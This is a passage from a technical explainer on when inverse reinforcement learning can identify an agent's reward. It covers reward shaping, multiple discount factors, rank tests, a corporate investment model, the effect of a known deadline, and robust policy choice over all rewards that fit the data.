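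The pushed object, with p' = p + v and v' = v + a, fails the condition because the force cannot affect the next position. Suppose the features are position, velocity and force, and the analyst has logs from agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The direction (0.05, −0.5, 0.45) is still a shaping direction for both agents, with potential −0.5p + 0.5v for the first and −0.1p + 0.9v for the second. Each potential is the shaping term of p at the other agent's discount factor, so the direction comes from shaping p twice, once with each discount factor.

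Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors are always enough for a quadratic reward, but their result covers only one state variable, which the action moves directly. Here the analyst needs either a third agent with another discount factor or the knowledge that the agent does not care about force to remove the undetermined direction in the weights.

Exogenous variables are a harder case, because observing more agents never removes the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues prove this in Corollary 6 for variables that may evolve differently in each setting. In the corridor with weather, z is a shaping term with potential −3.57z when the weather persists from one day to the next with probability 0.9. In a town where that probability is 0.6, the same term has potential −1.22z. Adding a separate constant to the reward for each value of the variable changes no one's behaviour.

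### The same question for weights

A linear reward restricts the possible differences to those the features can produce. Theorem 7 adds the feature matrix F to the test as d further columns and requires a rank of 2|S| + d, or one less if the features can produce a constant. If the features are independent, the analyst can avoid this large matrix by running the earlier single-agent test once per setting and looking for directions that appear in both results. This gives the same answer because the weights that fit both agents can vary only along a direction u that is a shaping direction in both settings. If either result is empty, that setting's agent alone is enough to fix the weights.

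Which second log to collect also depends on the result of the first test. If the test detects a transition-level direction, an analyst who wants to remove it should look for an agent with another discount factor rather than one on another floor. If the direction exists only on average, either may work.

The paper's experiment on the 100-square grid used no features. The reward combined a value for each square with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and zero for up. Two experts with γ = 0.9 were enough to recover this reward up to a constant when one slipped 40% of the time and the other 20%. Two experts with the same slip rate but different discount factors were also enough.

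Rolland and colleagues suggest that one expert can take the place of several agents if its environment changes over time, which they consider common in economics and finance. But the expert must treat each environment as permanent. If a hotel chain expects land prices to fall next year, that expectation already affects its choices this year, so those choices do not depend on this year's dynamics alone.

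### The investment model

The paper tests Theorem 7 on a model of a firm's investment decisions, taken from Strebulaev and Whited's work in corporate finance. The state is the firm's capital k and its productivity z, and z is exogenous. The firm chooses a rate of investment a, and its next capital is

k' = (1 − δ)k + ak,

where δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Rolland and colleagues divide k and z into 20 levels each, giving 400 states, and allow 20 investment rates. The two environments differ in how volatile productivity is, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for its shocks in one and 0.04 in the other.

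Without features, the rank is 552, but identification requires 799. This leaves 248 independent changes to the reward undetected, including adding a constant. Thirty-nine of them would arise for any pair of productivity processes, because the analyst can add any function of z to the reward or shape it with any function of k. The other 209 seem to arise because the two processes are too similar once placed on the grid.

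They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, z(k')^θ, where θ sets how quickly returns diminish; the capital left after wear, (1 − δ)k; and investment, ak. The true weights are (1, 1, −1). They report a rank of 803, the maximum for 2·400 + 3 columns, and conclude that the two experts identify the reward exactly.

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, casts doubt on that conclusion. The second and third features sum to k', so for the potential Φ = k,

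γk' − k = (γ − 1/(1 − δ))·(1 − δ)k + γ·ak.

This is a weighted sum of the two features on every transition, and productivity does not appear in it. If both environments have the same γ, u = (0, γ − 1/(1 − δ), γ) is a shaping direction in both. The matrix in Theorem 7 then has a null vector, and its rank is at most 802.

The ambiguity is large enough to matter. With illustrative values of γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, u is about (0, −0.21, 0.9), and the weights (1, 1, −1) and (1, 0.77, 0) explain the same behaviour. Under the first weights the firm pays the full price for its investment, while under the second investment is free but the capital left after wear is worth less. These two cases correspond to buying and renting in the hotel chain example.

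The most likely source of the extra rank is the grid. With 20 levels of capital, (1 − δ)k + ak will usually fall between two levels or beyond the highest one, so the program has to move it to an existing level. The formula for k' then holds only approximately, and the shaping direction disappears, as it did when the corridor's walls blocked commanded moves. This is a conjecture, because the paper does not describe how it places k' on the grid. The rank could also reach 803 if the two environments had different discount factors, but the paper mentions only the difference in volatility and does not give γ.

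If rounding is responsible, the simulated experts reveal the weights through small errors in the simulation. A real firm's capital does not jump to the nearest of 20 levels, so data on real firms would not contain this information. Data from firms that discount at different rates would, since the ratio between the last two entries of u depends on γ.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the reward

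An analyst who only wants to predict what agents will do in a new setting may not need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues' Theorem 11 shows that any reward that fits the observed agents predicts the right behaviour there if every change to the reward that those agents cannot reveal is also an expected shaping term in the new setting. If this condition fails, some reward fits all the observed agents but gives a suboptimal policy in the new setting. The analyst can test the condition before fitting any reward by comparing two ranks, one with and one without the new setting.

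For linear rewards, it is enough to check the condition on the remaining shaping directions. Position and progress meet it for any new floor at γ = 0.9, but not for any other discount factor. In the investment model, the condition held for a third environment where productivity shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6, although the first two experts had left 248 reward changes undetected.

Rolland and colleagues used a windy grid with 400 states, each recording the agent's square and one of four wind directions. The wind pushes the agent one extra step. Because the wind is exogenous, no number of experts can identify the reward. As the researchers added experts from places with different winds, the ambiguity shrank until there were four, then stayed the same. Any reward that fitted all four gave the right policy under a new distribution of winds.

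They conjecture that the number of experts needed, four, is linked to the number of wind directions, and a short argument supports this if the recorded wind is the one that pushes the agent. A reward change that is shaping under one distribution of winds is also shaping under another only if switching between the distributions shifts the average potential by the same amount in every square. Each new expert adds one such requirement. A distribution over four directions can differ from the first expert's in only three independent ways, so experts beyond the fourth add no new requirements. By the same argument, a wind with eight directions would take eight experts.

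Behaviour at two discount factors sometimes predicts behaviour at a third. Corollary 12 guarantees this if the dynamics include an action that can be taken before or after any other with the same distribution of outcomes. Moves on an open grid have this property. The condition is not necessary, because two experts with different discount factors still predicted a third in the windy grid, where walls break it. For the pushed object, pushing and then coasting leads to a different position from coasting and then pushing, and the prediction fails. Moving the weights along (0.05, −0.5, 0.45) does not change behaviour at γ = 0.9 or 0.5 but does at every other discount factor.

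These results all require demonstrators whose behavior reveals how much better one action is than another. Rolland and colleagues show that any strongly convex function of the policy can replace the entropy bonus, which covers a broader class of noisy agents. This result does not cover agents who always choose the best action, or who choose it except for a fixed share of random moves.

### Why a deadline helps

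A single agent in a single environment can also be enough if the task ends at a known time and the reward does not change along the way. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) analyse this case for deterministic dynamics in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When the agent starts in a fixed state and is soft-optimal, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of β times its return. The relative frequency of two paths therefore gives the difference between their returns. The rewards of single steps can then be recovered from the returns of paths if the paths mix the steps in enough different ways.

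Cao and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it must go to A, and from C it must go to B. Suppose there are seven steps, no discounting, and a reward that depends only on the state. The table shows how many steps three of the paths spend in each state.

| Path | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
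| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The returns of the first two paths differ by r_B − r_C, and those of the first and third by r_A + r_B − 2r_C. These differences determine the three rewards up to an additive constant.

Without a deadline, the same environment leaves the reward ambiguous. At γ = 0.9, adding 9 in A, −10 in B and −1 in C is shaping, with a potential of 0 in A and 10 in the other two states, so it does not change how an agent behaves in an endless task. With a seven-step deadline and the same discount factor, it adds 4.78 to the discounted return of any path that does not spend its last step in B, and nothing to a path that does. The agent changes its route in response, which the analyst can observe.

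The example works because the agent has a loop of two steps, A to B and back, and a loop of three, A to C to B and back. By combining them, it can fill almost any amount of time, so all the states are possible at the same late step. If every loop had an even length, the states would alternate as on the chessboard. Kim and colleagues prove that, when every step can eventually lead to every other, a long enough deadline fixes the reward if and only if the loop lengths have no common factor greater than 1. Their test computes the greatest common divisor of the loop lengths, in time proportional to the number of possible transitions. One state where the agent can stay put is enough to pass the test, because staying put is a loop of length 1.

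Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and to a known reward at the end. By their Theorem 3, the reward can be identified only if there is a single time at which the agent could be in any state. Given that, Theorem 4 makes the reward identifiable up to a constant exactly when different sequences of actions produce as many linearly independent vectors of expected discounted time spent in each state as there are states. For deterministic transitions with loops of coprime lengths R and R' through the starting state, a deadline of RR' + d steps is sufficient, where d is the number of steps to the farthest state. In the example this is 2·3 + 1 = 7.

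A known end date can also fail to identify the reward when transitions are random. Kim and colleagues give the case where every action leads to every state with equal probability. A soft-optimal agent with a state-only reward then picks its actions at random, however long the task lasts.

A known end date does not help fix the weights if the reward can change from step to step, because each step can then have its own potential. Using the end date therefore requires assuming that the agent values the same things throughout. It also makes data collection harder. The policy depends on the time left, so the analyst needs many complete runs, whereas one long run would be enough in an endless task.

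### What the agent must know about the end

The hotel chain example shows that the analyst has to know the payoff at the end. Suppose the town will take over every hotel building, without compensation, at the end of this year. If the operating cost is 1, the opening cost 10 and the scrap value 8, opening a hotel for the final year costs 11. Under the equivalent values (1.8, 2, 0), it costs 3.8, so the chain's choice in the final year distinguishes the two sets. If the chain can sell the building instead, its final payoff is the unknown scrap value. Opening then costs 11 − 0.9·8 = 3.8 under the first set and still 3.8 under the second, so the choice no longer distinguishes them.

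The agent must also know the deadline, which is easy to overlook when a log stops. Kim and colleagues recommend that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values build a maze in which the mouse can stand still, but this advice depends on the mouse knowing how long the trial lasts. In an endless task, the mouse is like the agent in the corridor, which can stay on any square, yet its demonstrations leave the weights on position and progress undetermined.

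Treating the end of a demonstration log as a deadline gives a definite reward estimate, but usually a wrong one. If the agent expects to go on forever, its policy π does not change as the log nears its end. In a model with a deadline and no terminal reward, the reward (1/β) log π(a|s) reproduces this constant policy at every step. Where the deadline makes the reward identifiable, this reward is the only solution, up to a constant. It is the advantage function that AIRL learns when its reward is not restricted to depend only on the state, and optimizing it gives the same policy under any new dynamics.

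As in the corridor, a distant deadline helps little in practice. In the three-state example, the addition was worth up to 4.78 with seven steps but is worth at most 0.05 with fifty. An analyst can compare behaviour early in the runs with behaviour near the end. If they look the same, the deadline provides little information.

### Acting on several possible rewards

When no second agent or deadline is available, the analyst may still have to choose a policy for a new setting. The usual approach is to pick one reward that fits the demonstrations and plan as if it were true. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that nothing justifies the pick and that the usual methods don't estimate how much return it could lose. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. The loss under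 a reward is the gap between the best possible return and the policy's return.

Suppose an analyst has a log of the corridor agent at γ = 0.9 and wants to use it to instruct a machine with the same reward but γ = 0.5. The machine is one square from the right-hand wall and decides once whether to take the last step, which carries an effort penalty of 3. If neither weight is negative, the possible weights on position and progress run from (1, 0) to (0, 9), so the step is worth between 1 and 9 before the penalty. Gradient ascent from zero returns (0.99, 0.11), which makes the step worth 1.1, so the machine stays. Staying loses 6 if the true weights are (0, 9), while always stepping loses at most 2. The robust choice is to step with probability 0.75, which has an expected loss of at most 1.5 under any of the possible weights.

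Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst loss, here 1.5, the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. It is zero if one policy is optimal under every reward that fits, which is the situation Theorem 11 describes. When that condition fails, the rank test does not measure the worst loss, which might be small enough to ignore. Each new log removes rewards from the set that fits. In the corridor, a log from an agent with γ = 0.7 would reduce the line of rewards to a single point and the worst loss to zero.

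The answer depends on the range of weights the analyst allows. If the position weight could be as high as 2, with a progress weight of −9, the step might be worth −7. The machine should then step with probability 0.375, and the worst loss rises to 3.75. The worst loss is unbounded if the weights are. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1, but that bound has to come from knowledge of the agent, not from the log. They prefer the worst case to an average because they assume no probability distribution over rewards. An analyst with a defensible prior could instead minimise the expected loss, and the prior would then determine the result, as in the earlier Bayesian fits.

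The paper's algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another, which is a narrower problem. If both policies run in the demonstrator's own environment from the same starting state, shaping cancels out of that difference, so the ambiguity the algorithm deals with comes from other sources, such as demonstrators who reveal only their best action. The paper's proposed applications include planning for new dynamics, where whether the worst case can be computed efficiently depends on the problem.
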